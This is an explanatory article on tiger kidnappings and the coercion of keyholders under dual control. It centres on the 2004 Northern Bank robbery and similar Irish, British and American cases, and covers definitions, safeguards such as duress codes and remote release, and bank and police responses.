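# Tiger kidnappings and the coercion of keyholders under dual control

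## What is a tiger kidnapping, and what is dual control for?

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals take a hostage, or claim to have one, and threaten to harm that person unless someone else commits a second crime for them. The person coerced is usually an employee with access to an employer's money, the hostage is usually a member of the employee's family, and the second crime is usually theft. Banks and cash depots, the traditional targets, commonly use dual control, a rule that a sensitive action such as opening a vault requires at least two authorised people acting together. The rule protects well against a thief on the staff, but less well against outsiders who are holding a cashier's husband or children. The same weakness matters to anyone who relies on several people to guard one thing, such as a bank's cash, a cryptocurrency wallet or the files that hold an AI model's capabilities.

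### Two crimes and two victims

RANE's *Ireland the latest tiger kidnapping trend* (2006), a note from a risk-analysis firm, describes a failed attempt. On 11 October 2006 a group of men tried to abduct a woman from her home in West Dublin. They apparently meant to hold her hostage to make her husband steal money or valuables from his workplace and bring them to an accomplice. They gave up when a relative in the house confronted them.

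Tiger kidnap is a label for a collection of offences and has no legal definition of its own, according to IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008), a security trade article that draws on the consultancy Control Risks. The most exact wording comes from a bill that the Irish party Fianna Fáil published after what The Irish Times' *'Tiger' jail term proposed* (2012) called a recent spate of such crimes. The Oireachtas' (Irish parliament's) *Criminal Justice (Aggravated False Imprisonment) Bill 2012* describes the false imprisonment of one or more people in order to coerce another person to commit theft or assist in it. The captors hold the first group "hostage as collateral" until the other person has met their demands. The bill proposed a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and a minimum of ten years unless the circumstances were exceptional.

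The bill uses the word "victim" only for the employee who has to do the stealing. The glossary of GISF, a security network for aid organisations, uses it in the same way. In its definition, the gang takes hostages and directs its demand at a "targeted victim", who must then take part in a crime. The hostages are also victims in the ordinary sense, but this usage helps to separate two roles that the word "kidnapping" conflates. The person whose freedom the gang takes away is normally not the person whose access it wants. Security planners call the second person a coerced insider, meaning an authorised person who acts against the organisation because of a threat to themselves or to someone else.

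Other definitions are looser about the second crime. OSAC's *Kidnapping*, a guide from a body within the US State Department, includes opening a vault, unlocking an office after hours and planting a bomb. Circuit Magazine's *Tiger kidnapping* also counts two crimes but calls the second extortion, which seems wrong because extortion is the link between the two. The second crime is whatever the coerced person then does, and it is the part that an employer's locks and procedures have some chance of stopping.

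### What it is not

*Abduction, kidnapping and hostage situations* (Humanitarian Outcomes, 2025) defines a ransom kidnapping as one in which the captors demand money or a political concession from the hostage's family or associates in exchange for release. A family pays a ransom with what it owns or can borrow, whereas the target of a tiger kidnapping hands over something that belongs to somebody else, and can do so only because an employer trusts them with it. An employer has little control over a family's savings, but it decides how much any one employee can release.

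Hostage-taking inside a bank is also more public than a tiger kidnapping. Humanitarian Outcomes uses "hostage-taking" for cases where the captive's location is known, and "siege" for those where security forces have also surrounded the captors. In a bank siege, the police know where everybody is, and the staff inside no longer need to raise an alarm. In a tiger kidnapping, the hostage is somewhere else, and the employee may look, to colleagues and on camera, like a person doing a normal job. OSAC cites an Irish case from 2015 in which criminals took an armoured-truck employee's family hostage, made him steal cash from his own truck during his route, and released the family after he handed it over.

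Extortion by threat alone is the crime hardest to distinguish from tiger kidnapping. A United Nations (2004) survey of national kidnapping laws found four common elements: taking someone's liberty without consent; using violence, threats or deception; holding the victim in a place that could not be found; and aiming for gain or influence. If a criminal tells a cashier that her family will suffer next month unless she steals, there is a threat and an aim of gain, but nobody has been seized or held in a hidden place. She may still have time to go to the police and get her family to safety, an option she loses once someone is holding them.

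However, IFSEC Insider's definition includes the "alleged holding" of hostages, so a case can count even if nobody has been taken. The article says that fake cases were fairly common in the previous decade but had since given way to real ones. A keyholder who believes a false claim faces much the same choice as one who hears a true one. Humanitarian Outcomes adds that AI has recently helped criminals fake kidnappings.

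### How common it is

Tiger kidnapping is probably rarer than its reputation suggests, though the records are poor. A speaker at Chatham House, the London policy institute, called tiger kidnaps "a rather obscure corner of the kidnap world", though one with a new iteration at present. *Tracking Kidnappings in London* (Surtees, Tankebe and Bland, 2019) sorted 924 kidnap reports that the Metropolitan Police recorded between April 2006 and March 2011 into nine types. Straightforward ransom cases made up 56 of them, or 6 per cent. The typology has no tiger category. The closest match, "coerced to commit a crime", is a sub-heading within a group of 374 gang, criminal and drug cases and is not counted separately.

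Some tiger kidnappings may be missing from that data. Surtees and colleagues used the Home Office definition of kidnap, under which the offender carries a person away or detains them intending to do so later. Under that definition, holding a family in their own living room is closer to false imprisonment, which the Home Office counts under a separate code. Senior police officers used a different definition, under which the offender holds a hostage to extort valuables or a "substantial concession", and tiger kidnappings easily meet it.

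Ireland did count tiger kidnappings by name. In the Oireachtas (2010), the justice minister listed one incident in 2007 and one in 2008. A later ministerial answer, in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2013), listed five in 2007 and two in 2008. The first answer covered staff of financial institutions and their relations, while the second covered staff of companies that had signed up to a set of anti-kidnapping protocols, which probably explains the difference. The later figures total 36 incidents between 2005 and November 2013, with a peak of eight in 2010. After a large bank robbery in 2009, Charlie Flanagan, a member of the Irish parliament, put the rate at almost one a week. The official figure for that year was six, far below his estimate even allowing for businesses outside the protocols.

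IFSEC Insider gives seven reported cases in the United Kingdom in 2001 and 20 in 2006. The article calls this a 100 per cent increase, but the number nearly tripled. The British and Irish figures don't show how often the criminals got what they wanted, and the Irish police had a policy of not disclosing the sums.

### The name, and the link to the IRA

A tiger kidnapping is so called because the gang first stalks its victims, as a tiger stalks its prey. flyingpenguin's blog post *Tiger Kidnapping* quotes a line from The Times, about the 2006 robbery of a cash depot in Kent, that attributes the term to "the predatory stalking that precedes it".

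Accounts usually trace the method to Northern Ireland. During the Troubles, the decades of conflict there over British rule, the Irish Republican Army forced people to deliver explosives, in some cases by holding others captive. These became known as proxy bombs. OSAC treats proxy bombing as a variety of tiger kidnapping and says that the IRA popularised the style, which is a weaker claim than saying the IRA invented it. The mechanism is the same, except that the coerced person delivers a bomb instead of money. Bank robbers may have learned the method from the paramilitaries, but OSAC offers no evidence that they did.

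Popular accounts date the first recorded tiger kidnapping to 1972, on weak evidence. The date goes back to a BBC News article of January 2008, and neither OSAC nor IFSEC Insider repeats it. According to the same accounts, the term appeared only in the 1980s, so somebody must have applied it to the 1972 case in hindsight.

### What two keyholders are for

Suppose a vault door has two combination locks. The branch manager knows one combination, the head cashier knows the other, and the door opens only when both have been dialled. Each of them is a keyholder, a person whose key, code or approval is needed to open the vault. Dual control is the requirement that both of them act. The arrangement also relies on split knowledge, the practice of dividing a combination or key so that no one person holds all of it.

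Dual control and split knowledge usually go together, but they are different. A bank could tell both employees both combinations and order them to open the vault only together. That would be dual control as a policy, but either employee could break it by coming back alone at night. Under split knowledge, each employee knows only one combination, so neither can open the vault alone. This protection can be lost. If the cashier once sees the manager dial, the cashier can open the door alone from then on, even though the lock hasn't changed.

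Dual control protects against three ordinary problems: dishonest employees, mistakes, and lost or stolen keys. A dishonest employee cannot empty the vault alone and has to recruit a colleague, who may report the plan to the police. A second person may also notice that the delivery note is wrong or that the door is still open. A thief who gets one key or combination has only half of what he needs. Dual control also protects honest staff, because each keyholder sees what the other does and can vouch for them if money goes missing.

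In each of these cases, the problem affects only one keyholder, and the other is free to refuse. The protection depends entirely on that refusal, and a hostage changes its consequences. A cashier who refuses to dial for a crooked manager loses nothing and may be thanked. But if a gang is holding the manager's children, the cashier may believe that the children will die if he or she refuses, and most people would not blame the cashier for dialling.

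Advice on tiger kidnapping nevertheless often recommends a two-person rule for vaults and cash boxes. IFSEC Insider says that on-site dual controls and time locks can deter other types of crime, but that case studies show they are less effective against this one, because the criminals work through the human "key", the person who can open the lock. Professional Security's *Tiger kidnap warning* traces that idea to a Control Risks report. The claim comes from people who sell security advice, and the article does not say how many cases it is based on or how they turned out. The reasoning holds without those cases, though, because if the keyholder for a second lock on the same door works in the same building, the coerced employee can try to get that person to cooperate too.

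### Collusion, deception and coercion

There are three ways to get past two keyholders without breaking the lock, and they differ in what the keyholders know and what they want.

In collusion, both keyholders know about the theft and agree to it. The manager and the cashier split the money. Banks try to prevent this by vetting staff, changing who works together and auditing the cash afterwards.

In deception, at least one keyholder does not know that a crime is taking place. For example, the manager tells the cashier that head office has ordered an urgent transfer, and the cashier believes it and dials their combination. The defence is to give the second keyholder an independent way to check the story and the authority to insist on checking it.

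A coerced keyholder knows they are helping a robbery and does not want to. Vetting is of little use against coercion, because robbers can coerce honest staff too. Checking the story does not help either when the person who would check it is under the same threat. The robbers may coerce both keyholders at once, as they did at the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, or coerce one and leave that person to deal with the other.

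The second pattern mixes the categories. *Kidnapping Part 5*, by the security firm TorchStone Global, recounts the case of an American banker whose wife and baby son were held by kidnappers. They told him to open the vault and bring them the money. He got his branch manager to open it and took them about $195,000. The gang needed to threaten only the banker. Either the threat also coerced the manager, who knew about the hostages and wanted to save a colleague's family, or the manager was deceived into thinking the request was routine.

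Rank makes this easier, because a cashier who would question an odd request from an equal may well obey the same request from a manager. IFSEC Insider recommends that contract security guards report to a manager away from the site, so that a site manager under duress has no authority to order them aside. Dual control is likewise weaker when one keyholder takes orders from the other.

### Four devices

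Banks add several devices to plain dual control, and their names are easy to confuse. A duress code is an alternative code that appears to work normally but secretly raises an alarm. A time lock will not open before a preset hour, even with the right combination. A time-delay lock accepts the right code at any time but opens only after a fixed wait. Remote release requires someone away from the site to release the lock or approve the action.

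The duress code alerts others, and the two kinds of lock slow the theft down. Only remote release changes who has to agree, because it moves one of the necessary people out of the building. The IFSEC Insider article describes remote dual or triple controls, with a clear duress procedure, as the benchmark for high-risk sites. The Irish justice minister asked for something similar in 2010, saying that banks should have systems under which employees "placed under terrible duress" could not reach large amounts of cash at all.

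## How was the Northern Bank robbed through its own keyholders?

On Monday 20 December 2004, two employees of the Northern Bank in Belfast took £26.5 million out of its cash centre and loaded it into a van for a gang. Neither man could get at the money alone, so the gang coerced both at once by threatening their families. Prosecutors later put one of the two on trial as an accomplice, and the trial revealed more about the bank's safeguards, and the state they were in, than a bank would normally disclose.

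The cash centre was in the basement of the bank's headquarters in Donegall Square West. According to Associated Press' *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*, its vault supplied 95 branches and hundreds of cash machines, and it held far more than usual that day because of the Christmas trade. The vault had two keyholders, a manager and a supervisor. For Monday's late shift, these were Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager in his mid-thirties, and Chris Ward, a junior colleague aged 23.

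### Sunday night: two households

Ward lived with his parents in Poleglass, on the edge of west Belfast. McMullan and his wife lived in an isolated house outside Loughinisland in County Down, about 20 miles away. These locations are given in both Ward's interviews and reports of the trial, as is the fact that the gang drove Ward to McMullan. Some later accounts swap the two homes.

Men arrived at the Wards' house at about 10 p.m. on Sunday 19 December, according to *Northern Bank Robbery* by the television channel Crime+Investigation. They held Ward's parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend there for about 24 hours. In The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*, Ward recalled the men saying that his family would die if he didn't cooperate. They made him fetch his work uniform and took him away.

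The robbers came to Loughinisland dressed as police officers and told McMullan that there had been a road accident and he had to identify a relative's body. Once inside, they put a gun to his head. McMullan testified that they repeatedly threatened to kill his wife if the robbery went wrong, and that he believed them (The Irish Times, *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife*). At about 11.30 p.m. they took her away blindfolded. Early press reports call her Karen McMullan, while court reports call her Kyran. The early reports also said the gang drove her straight into a forest, but The Irish Times reported from the trial that they first held her in an unidentified house and left her tied up in the forest at the end.

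The first safeguard the gang faced was the division of access between two people. John O'Connor, a former commander at Scotland Yard, told Associated Press the day after the robbery that the gang had probably picked two officials because the vault had two sets of combinations and nobody knew both. O'Connor wasn't working on the case, so this was an informed guess, but it is consistent with the later revelation that the two men the gang seized were the two keyholders on the rota.

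If he was right, the split combinations did make the robbery harder. The gang had to seize a second household, guard it for a day and trust more of its members not to talk. O'Connor thought the gang must have had more than a dozen people, with at least four guarding each family. But the split combinations only increased the number of people needed, and the gang had enough.

The second safeguard was that the keyholders changed. Ward had finished the rota for the Monday late shift only on the Friday afternoon, so anyone planning the robbery had one weekend to learn both names. Irish Examiner's *Seized banker denies knowing keyholder rota* reports that McMullan insisted at Ward's trial that he hadn't known who the second keyholder was until the gang delivered Ward to his house. If so, the robbers knew who both keyholders were before McMullan did. How they knew became the central question of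 the trial.

### Monday: an ordinary shift

The gang questioned McMullan about the bank's security until the early hours and left the house around 6 a.m. They gave McMullan and Ward mobile phones and told them to keep in touch all day. The two men drove to Belfast together, went into the bank separately to look normal, and started work about midday.

For the next six hours they were among colleagues, in a building with guards and telephones. The bank had a confidential helpline that staff were supposed to ring in this situation. Ward said he could not use it, because if he had, "your family were gone". The gang would also notice quickly if either man stopped answering the phone in his pocket.

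Arthur Harvey QC, who defended Ward, told the court that the panic button was not connected and that an alarm at the entrance had never been activated. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told* reports these as defence claims. McMullan testified that he had been unaware of these alleged failures, but he confirmed that the double security doors into his department had been faulty for weeks and that he had reported them.

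An unconnected panic button is a serious fault in a cash centre, but it probably made no difference that day. Somebody would have had to press it, and neither man was willing to take even the smaller risk of raising the alarm by telephone. The faulty doors mattered even less, because they were meant to keep unauthorised people out of the department, and everyone involved in moving the money had a pass.

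### After closing

At about 6 p.m., roughly 90 minutes after the bank had closed, Ward walked out of the building with a sports bag containing a little over £1 million. He handed it to a man in Upper Queen Street, a few yards away, and went back in. Ward himself described this handover, which took place before the main theft. Police described it to Associated Press as a trial run, and the court saw camera footage of him leaving with the bag. The Crown said the bag reassured the robbers that everything was going to plan, according to News Sniffer's *26m bank trial shown CCTV footage*. Police said that the gang sent its van only after deciding that nobody had raised the alarm.

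The bag also gave the bank its best chance of noticing the robbery. A search of everyone leaving the building would have found the £1 million inside, and such a search works even if the keyholders are dishonest or coerced. Finding the money would, however, have put both families in danger. Harvey claimed that Maybin, the security company guarding the building, had failed to control who went in and out. McMullan said only that he always wore his pass, whether or not a guard checked it.

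Over the next two hours the two men emptied much of the vault. Footage shows them loading boxes of new £50 and £100 notes into a lift, and later two large steel cages wrapped in black polythene, which the Crown said held used notes. They reportedly told the guards they were taking out rubbish. They then entered the codes for the outer and inner steel doors at the vehicle entrance. The van took a first load at about 7 p.m. and came back for a second at about 8 p.m.

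Ward and Detective Superintendent Andy Sproule, who spoke for the police, both said that no robber entered the bank at any point. Footage of the two employees doing the loading supports them, although Crime+Investigation says that the men let the gang in. The guards, coded doors and vault were there to stop strangers, and no stranger tried to get past them. If the vault had a time lock, it did not keep the cash from the two employees that evening.

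The robbery came closest to being interrupted after two shoppers saw two men hanging around a white van beside the bank at about 8.10 p.m. The men seemed to be wearing wigs. The shoppers told a traffic warden, who told the police. Two constables arrived at 8.18 p.m., just after the van had left for the second time. They reported nothing amiss and carried on with their patrol. It is hard to blame them, since no lock was broken and no alarm was ringing.

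The cameras also failed to stop the robbery. Harvey said that they had covered virtually every moment of the day, but anyone watching live would have seen two authorised employees doing their normal job of moving cash around a cash centre. The recordings were useful only as evidence, and police could not get the pictures from one of the bank's two systems for at least two months because it was overheating.

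After 9 p.m., on the gang's orders, McMullan and Ward drove to Ward's home, where three robbers met them. The robbers eventually said that McMullan's wife was safe, and left. She had been released in Drumkeeragh Forest Park, worked herself free and reached a house at about 11 p.m. with hypothermia, cuts and bruises. Her arrival raised the first alarm, and Ward called the police shortly afterwards, nearly three hours after the van had left.

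Don Price, the bank's chief executive, denied that its security was lax but conceded in The Irish Times' *Bank to reissue #300m in altered notes* that the hostage-taking had made its security strategies fail. His denial is hard to accept if even some of Harvey's list was accurate, but his concession seems right. Repairing every fault on the list would not have changed the central problem, which was that the two frightened people the gang had already reached could complete the whole job without anyone else.

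### The case against Chris Ward

Police at first treated both men as victims. In November 2005 they arrested Ward, and prosecutors charged him with robbery and false imprisonment. His trial, before a judge without a jury, began in September 2008.

The case was circumstantial, as the prosecution said from the start. It relied mainly on the rota, which the Crown claimed Ward had changed to put himself on duty with a vault key that day, according to BBC News' *Bank man 'was £26m raid insider'*. Gordon Kerr QC, prosecuting, also compared how the robbers had treated the two households. He said they had assaulted the McMullans and taken a hostage away to an unknown place, but had got into the Wards' home with a simple request, shown no weapons, and left the family there. Kerr also said that there were discrepancies in the men's accounts, and that Ward had taken over telephone contact with the robbers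 although they had told McMullan that he was "the boss".

Most of this evidence could fit an innocent man as well as a guilty one. A gang might use less force on a household that gave in at once, and a family guarded in its own living room is still held hostage. The case therefore depended on the rota, which was too weak to support it. Harvey showed that the rota hung on the inside of a door in the cash centre, where 35 or 40 staff could read it, as could cleaners, security staff and people from a delivery company. He also revealed that another employee had told police about being approached in a pub that September and asked about the cash centre.

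The prosecution dropped its case after a month. Kerr told the court that differences had arisen over how Ward came to be on the late shift, and that it would not be proper to continue. Mr Justice McLaughlin found Ward not guilty on 9 October 2008 and called the decision to stop "fully justified and proper", as The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses* reports. By then the bank had dismissed Ward. His solicitor said the prosecution had failed to disclose material supporting Ward's account, and that the police investigation had been politically motivated.

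McMullan told the court he had always believed that somebody inside the cash centre had supplied the information. The acquittal does not rule that out, but the names of both keyholders were on the back of a door, so the robbers could have learned them without a keyholder's help.

The trial also shows that the evidence from a coerced robbery may reveal little about who was coerced. The Crown relied most on footage of Ward leaving with the bag, but a terrified employee would have acted just as a colluding one would. Harvey complained that the Crown had picked sequences concentrating on Ward, when the full recording showed him and McMullan "acting jointly" throughout. The state called McMullan a victim and Ward a robber, although the two men had done much the same things on camera.

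### Who was behind it

Hugh Orde, the chief constable of Northern Ireland, blamed the Provisional IRA for the robbery on 7 January 2005. The British and Irish governments agreed. On 17 January their ministers Paul Murphy and Dermot Ahern said they were "100% convinced", according to 4NI's *Northern Bank to relocate staff following robbery* (2005).

The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which the British and Irish governments had set up to report on paramilitary activity, concluded "firmly" that the Provisional IRA had planned and carried out the robbery with its leadership's prior knowledge and authorisation. It said that some senior members of Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, were also senior IRA members and had helped to sanction a series of robberies that included this one.

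The IRA denied involvement, first through unnamed sources two days before Christmas and then in a signed statement. Sinn Féin said that Martin McGuinness, one of its leaders, had asked the IRA and believed its denial. The party declined to meet the Commission, saying it would serve no useful purpose.

The Commission said that it had tested its conclusion against other explanations, but it published none of the underlying material and acknowledged that it was not a criminal court. Outsiders therefore have to take its judgement largely on trust. The scale of the operation and the IRA's record of coercing people through their families support the conclusion, though neither proves it. The prosecution did not mention the IRA in its opening statement at Ward's trial. The judge said only that the gang, whether it came from an organisation, a criminal group or both, had been prepared to use "the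 tactics of terrorism" against innocent people.

Later work has named suspects but produced no convictions for the robbery. Prosecutors withdrew charges against three other men, and police never found the van, according to Magill's *'No evidence' against final man accused of Northern Bank robbery*. A BBC documentary re-examined the evidence in 2021 but could not identify a culprit, according to Business Post's *TV review*. State papers released in 2025 record that British officials privately told their Irish counterparts in January 2005 that Bobby Storey, a senior Belfast republican who has since died, had organised the robbery. The papers confirm what officials believed at the time, but no court has tested the allegation.

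### Making the money hard to spend

The first estimates of the loss were around £20 million. The bank's audit found that it was £26.5 million, but police did not let the bank release that figure until 7 January. That day the bank also announced that it would withdraw and replace almost all of its own banknotes.

Northern Bank was one of several commercial banks in Northern Ireland that printed their own notes. A banknote is a promise by the bank that issued it, and a new note that has never left the vault has cost that bank little more than the printing. The bank loses the face value only if somebody spends the note and the bank later has to honour it. Northern Bank could therefore still avoid much of the loss on the new notes after the robbery, if it could keep them from being spent.

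BBC News' *Northern Bank withdraws its notes* (2005) gives the breakdown:

| Part of the haul | Amount | Effect of the reissue |
|---|---|---|
| New Northern Bank notes with recorded serial numbers | £16.5 million | Old design stands out, and staff can check the number when a note comes in |
| Used Northern Bank notes | £5.5 million | Old design stands out, but nothing identifies a note as stolen |
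| Mixed notes from other banks | £4.5 million | None |

Crime+Investigation divides the haul differently. It says the bank had no record of the serial numbers of £1.15 million in new £50 and £100 notes, so even some of the new money may have been untraceable.

Serial numbers alone are a weak defence, because shopkeepers don't check £20 notes against a list. The replacement notes had a different colour, a new logo and new serial prefixes. Once they were in circulation, anyone holding a large quantity of the old notes had to explain it or take them to a bank, where staff would be looking for the stolen numbers. The reissue cost up to £5 million and made £22 million of the haul, about five-sixths of it, harder to use.

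Orde overstated the effect of the reissue when he said that the stolen money would "not be worth anything" afterwards (Irish Examiner, *Northern Bank to reissue all notes, stolen cash 'worthless'*). Price admitted that the robbers would still be able to spend old notes, and the bank had not set a date for refusing them when he announced the plan. Printing also took time, so the exchange of £240 million in notes did not begin until 14 March 2005, twelve weeks after the robbery. That left the gang most of the winter to pass used notes in small amounts.

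The stolen notes were hard to spend. Traders elsewhere in the United Kingdom often refuse Northern Irish notes. Jeffrey Robinson, who wrote a book on money laundering, told the Associated Press within days that the haul was "fundamentally useless". Ten years later, another specialist thought the gang might still be having trouble spending some of it, according to the Irish Examiner's *Northern Bank robbers 'still struggling to spend £26.5m'*.

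Some of the money did move, though. Shouldice (2006) reports in *Gardai Complete Money-Laundering File* that Irish police believed almost £5 million had gone to Cork for laundering, and that they matched £2.4 million found at a financial adviser's home there with stolen notes. Another man in the area panicked and burned the cash he was keeping. Patterson is more sceptical, writing in *The mystery behind Northern Ireland’s £26.5m bank heist* that the only money conclusively linked to the robbery turned up almost in the police's own backyard. He seems to mean the roughly £50,000 to £60,000 found in the toilets of a police sports club. Police thought somebody had planted that money as a distraction.

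According to *Northern Bank heist 15 years on* (Lyons, 2019), the adviser, Ted Cunningham, is the only person jailed in relation to the robbery. A Cork court convicted him in 2009 of laundering more than £3 million and sentenced him to ten years. The appeal court quashed the conviction in 2012 because the search warrant was invalid. At his retrial in 2014 he pleaded guilty to laundering about £275,000 and received a suspended sentence. He has since maintained his innocence, and in 2023 he began a new case to clear his name.

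Northern Bank could devalue most of the stolen money because it had issued those notes and could replace them with new ones. It could not do this with the £4.5 million in other banks' notes. Few other victims of tiger kidnappings could do the same, and a depot robbed of gold or foreign currency would have been unable to devalue any of what it lost.

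## What do other cases show about when coercion succeeds?

The Northern Bank gang coerced both keyholders before either reached the vault. In most of the other well-documented cases, the gang coerced only one employee, who then had to get the money past colleagues whose families were safe. The Irish cases suggest that the outcome depended a good deal on those colleagues, especially on how soon one of them told the police.

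### The Securitas depot, 2006

On 21 February 2006 an armed gang kidnapped the manager of a Securitas cash depot in Tonbridge, Kent, on his way home from work, and took his family hostage. Kent Police said in February 2026 that the gang forced him to let them into the depot overnight. Seven masked men then held the staff inside at gunpoint and took almost £53 million, still the UK's biggest cash robbery.

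In this case, coercion through the family got the gang into the building, but from then on it was an ordinary armed robbery. Kent Police do not say how many people had to act together to open the vault, but a second keyholder on the night shift would have been facing a gun as well.

The gang also had a willing helper, Ermir Hysenaj, who worked at the depot. He gave the robbers its layout and security procedures and secretly filmed the interior, according to The Independent. Dual control exists partly to stop employees like Hysenaj, and it may have worked in his case, since the gang still had to coerce the manager to get in.

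The robbers spent an hour and six minutes inside the Securitas depot, according to KentOnline's trial report, *Securitas raiders 'left £154m behind at depot'*. They left about three-quarters of the cash behind because their lorry was full, which seems to have been the only limit on the loss. They locked everyone in cages as they left, including the manager's wife and child, so probably no one could have called the police in time.

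Detectives arrested the gang within days after a tip-off, and recovered £21 million. More than £30 million is still missing. KentOnline reports that a judge gave four of the men indeterminate sentences, and its *Britain's biggest heist* records a 20-year term for Hysenaj.

### The Bank of Ireland and the alert procedure

Three years later a gang took €7.66 million from the Bank of Ireland's cash centre at College Green, Dublin, by coercing one junior employee, Shane Travers, then 24. Armed men held him overnight at a house in County Kildare with his partner, her mother and her five-year-old nephew. On the morning of 27 February 2009 they drove the other three away and sent him to work. He collected the cash and drove it to a railway station at Clontarf, where a gang member took his car.

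RTÉ's *Family held hostage as €7m stolen from BoI* reported that the gang had beaten his partner and released the family after the handover. She later testified that the men had left the three of them tied up in an abandoned van and that they eventually freed themselves.

Other employees were in the building while Travers filled the bags. The Irish Times' *Complete review of security promised after €7.6m robbery* reports that the gang had given him photographs of his colleagues and their homes to show to those colleagues, so that they would not raise the alarm until he had left. A later court report, The Irish Times' *Man jailed for handling stolen cash*, describes pictures of his partner's family and of one colleague's home. In either version, the threat extended to people the gang had never held. Dermot Ahern, the justice minister, was shocked that robbers could take so much by targeting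 one man, but in effect they had coerced several people through him.

The banks already had an agreed procedure for this situation. They had worked it out with the Garda Síochána, the Irish police, whose officers are called gardaí. The details are secret, but the outline is public:

- Staff must raise the alarm the moment they are separated from the kidnappers, according to Irish Examiner's *Heist similar to Northern Bank robbery*.
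- The bank must tell gardaí as soon as it knows, according to Irish Examiner's *Ahern 'concerned' over delay in notifying gardaí about tiger raid*.
- Gardaí must hear before the money leaves the building, so that they have time to organise a response.

Crisis management teams then take over. According to a ministerial answer in the Oireachtas (2010), their first aim is the hostages' safe return, and arrests come second.

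Under this outline, a frightened employee would have to tell somebody, which neither of the two men at the Northern Bank was willing to do. Nobody would have to defy the gang openly or keep the cash in the vault.

The Bank of Ireland did not follow the procedure. According to Doyle, in *Banks pledge review of security*, it rang gardaí at least ten minutes after Travers had driven off. The station was less than two miles away, so he would have been almost there by then. The delay left police very little time to follow the car.

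Ahern said he was not criticising the people involved. Richie Boucher, the bank's new chief executive, emailed all staff that day to remind them of the procedures. Within days the main banks and building societies, along with the post office, agreed to review their security and report back to the police.

Kidnappings continued after the reviews. On 23 October 2009 a gang seized the husband and two small children of an official at the Bank of Ireland's branch in Inchicore, Dublin. The Irish Times' *Third kidnapping this year involving B of I staff* put the loss at about €300,000, but a court later heard that it was nearly €250,000, according to the newspaper's *Man gets 10 years for kidnapping and robbery*. This time the bank reportedly waited more than two hours before telling gardaí. A six-year-old boy was the first hostage to get free and raise the alarm.

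Ahern said he had "grave concerns" and summoned the heads of the banks. In the Oireachtas (2009), he said further measures would follow but disclosed only one, a limit on employees' access to cash. It may have been the most useful, because it works even if nobody makes the telephone call.

### What the staff union said

The Irish Bank Officials' Association objected to the idea that the coerced employee should raise the alarm. It argued this most fully after a later robbery, in which a gang took about €200,000 from an AIB branch in Crumlin, Dublin. Officials again concluded that the bank had not followed procedures. Garda Síochána's *Court appearance for tiger kidnapping* (2010) describes what appears to be the same case. The gang made its demand at about 1.30 a.m. on 22 June 2010 and released the hostage about twelve hours later.

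Larry Broderick, the union's general secretary, called it "intolerable" to expect someone under such a threat to risk their own or their family's safety, according to The Irish Times' *IBOA defends bank staff*. He left room for other procedures that flag abnormal cash withdrawals. This distinction seems sensible, because a withdrawal of €200,000 in a bag is odd enough for someone else to notice, and that person's family is not being held.

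The union had been uneasy about keyholding for years. In 2003 its members resolved that the union should instruct them not to act as keyholders unless security improved by September, according to the Irish Examiner's *Tiger kidnappings* (2003). After another kidnapping, the union warned all 20,000 members to think carefully before agreeing to the role, BreakingNews.ie reported. Dual control needs at least two people to accept that role, and each of them exposes another household to the risk of kidnapping.

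Travers's treatment can't have reassured them. Gardaí questioned him for 48 hours in January 2010 and released him without charge. The Sunday World, which had written about his arrest, later accepted that he was a "wholly innocent victim" and paid him damages (The Irish Times, *Sunday World agrees to pay damages to bank worker in defamation case*). He told the jury he had been unable to return to work since the robbery. He also sued the bank, claiming it had tried to make him a scapegoat (Irish Examiner, *Bank official sues over tiger kidnap*).

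### Two branches, two telephone decisions

Two smaller Dublin robberies make a closer comparison, because in both of them the bank's managers knew about the hostages before any money moved.

At National Irish Bank's branch in Killester, a gang held the mother and two teenage sisters of a 23-year-old employee from 9.30 on a Monday evening. Managers gave him about €270,000 from the safe, and he left it at a drop-off point at 10.30 the next morning. The managers had also agreed to the gang's demand not to tell gardaí, according to the Irish Examiner's *Bank agreed to open safe after employee's family were held hostage*. The gang and the money had gone by the time gardaí heard at 11.43, when the mother and one of the sisters reached a house and raised the alarm.

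In the other case, five armed men broke into the home of an Ulster Bank official at 6.30 a.m. and drove his partner away in the boot of a car. He went to work in Kimmage and told his manager, and the bank immediately told gardaí. The Irish Times' *Hostage gang's attempt to rob bank foiled* reports that armed officers then spread out around the area. At about 11 a.m. the gang rang the official, and he left more than €100,000 in his car on a side street as instructed. Officers watched a man collect it. The gang released the official's partner at noon, once they knew the man had the cash. Police then stopped the man's car and recovered all the money.

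In Kimmage, coercion worked up to the handover. The official obeyed, the bank released the money, and the gang freed the hostage because it believed the robbery had succeeded. The robbery failed afterwards because the police had been told in time to follow the cash, not because a lock or second keyholder stopped it.

Senior gardaí were angry about the Killester payment. In The Irish Times' *Garda anger at bank's ransom payment*, one said that paying quietly sent "a very dangerous message" to others planning similar attacks. But the managers had reason to think that three people might die if they rang the police, and a bank can afford to lose €270,000. The harm from paying quietly falls mostly on other banks' staff, though, because gangs will see them as easier targets. Ahern later argued in parliament that tiger kidnappings would stop only when they stopped succeeding. He was probably right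 about the long run, but it is hard to ask a manager to refuse to pay while kidnappers are holding an employee's mother.

### The American series

Michael Benanti and Brian Witham targeted American banks and credit unions in 2014 and 2015. In the ruling that upheld Benanti's convictions, Judge Kethledge described their first robbery as old-fashioned, with masks and sawed-off shotguns. In the later robberies, they kidnapped a bank executive.

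On 23 February 2015 the kidnappers seized an executive of the Achieve Financial credit union in New Britain, Connecticut, and taped a bomb to his body, according to CU Times' *Hostage Terror Ordeal* (2016). NBC Connecticut reports that the bomb was fake. They also kidnapped his mother, according to Associated Press' *Life prison sentence for man in 4-state robbery hostage case*. The robbery failed even though the device made the executive a hostage as well as the coerced insider.

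They then moved to Tennessee, where they extorted or tried to extort money from three institutions in April, July and October 2015. The dates come from *Michael Anthony Benanti And Brian Scott Witham Indicted For Armed Bank Extortions* (2015), by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee. According to CU Times' *CFO Armed Robbery Case Remains Unsolved* (2016), they forced a credit-union employee and her young son to help them in the October case, and local media said the attempt yielded no money.

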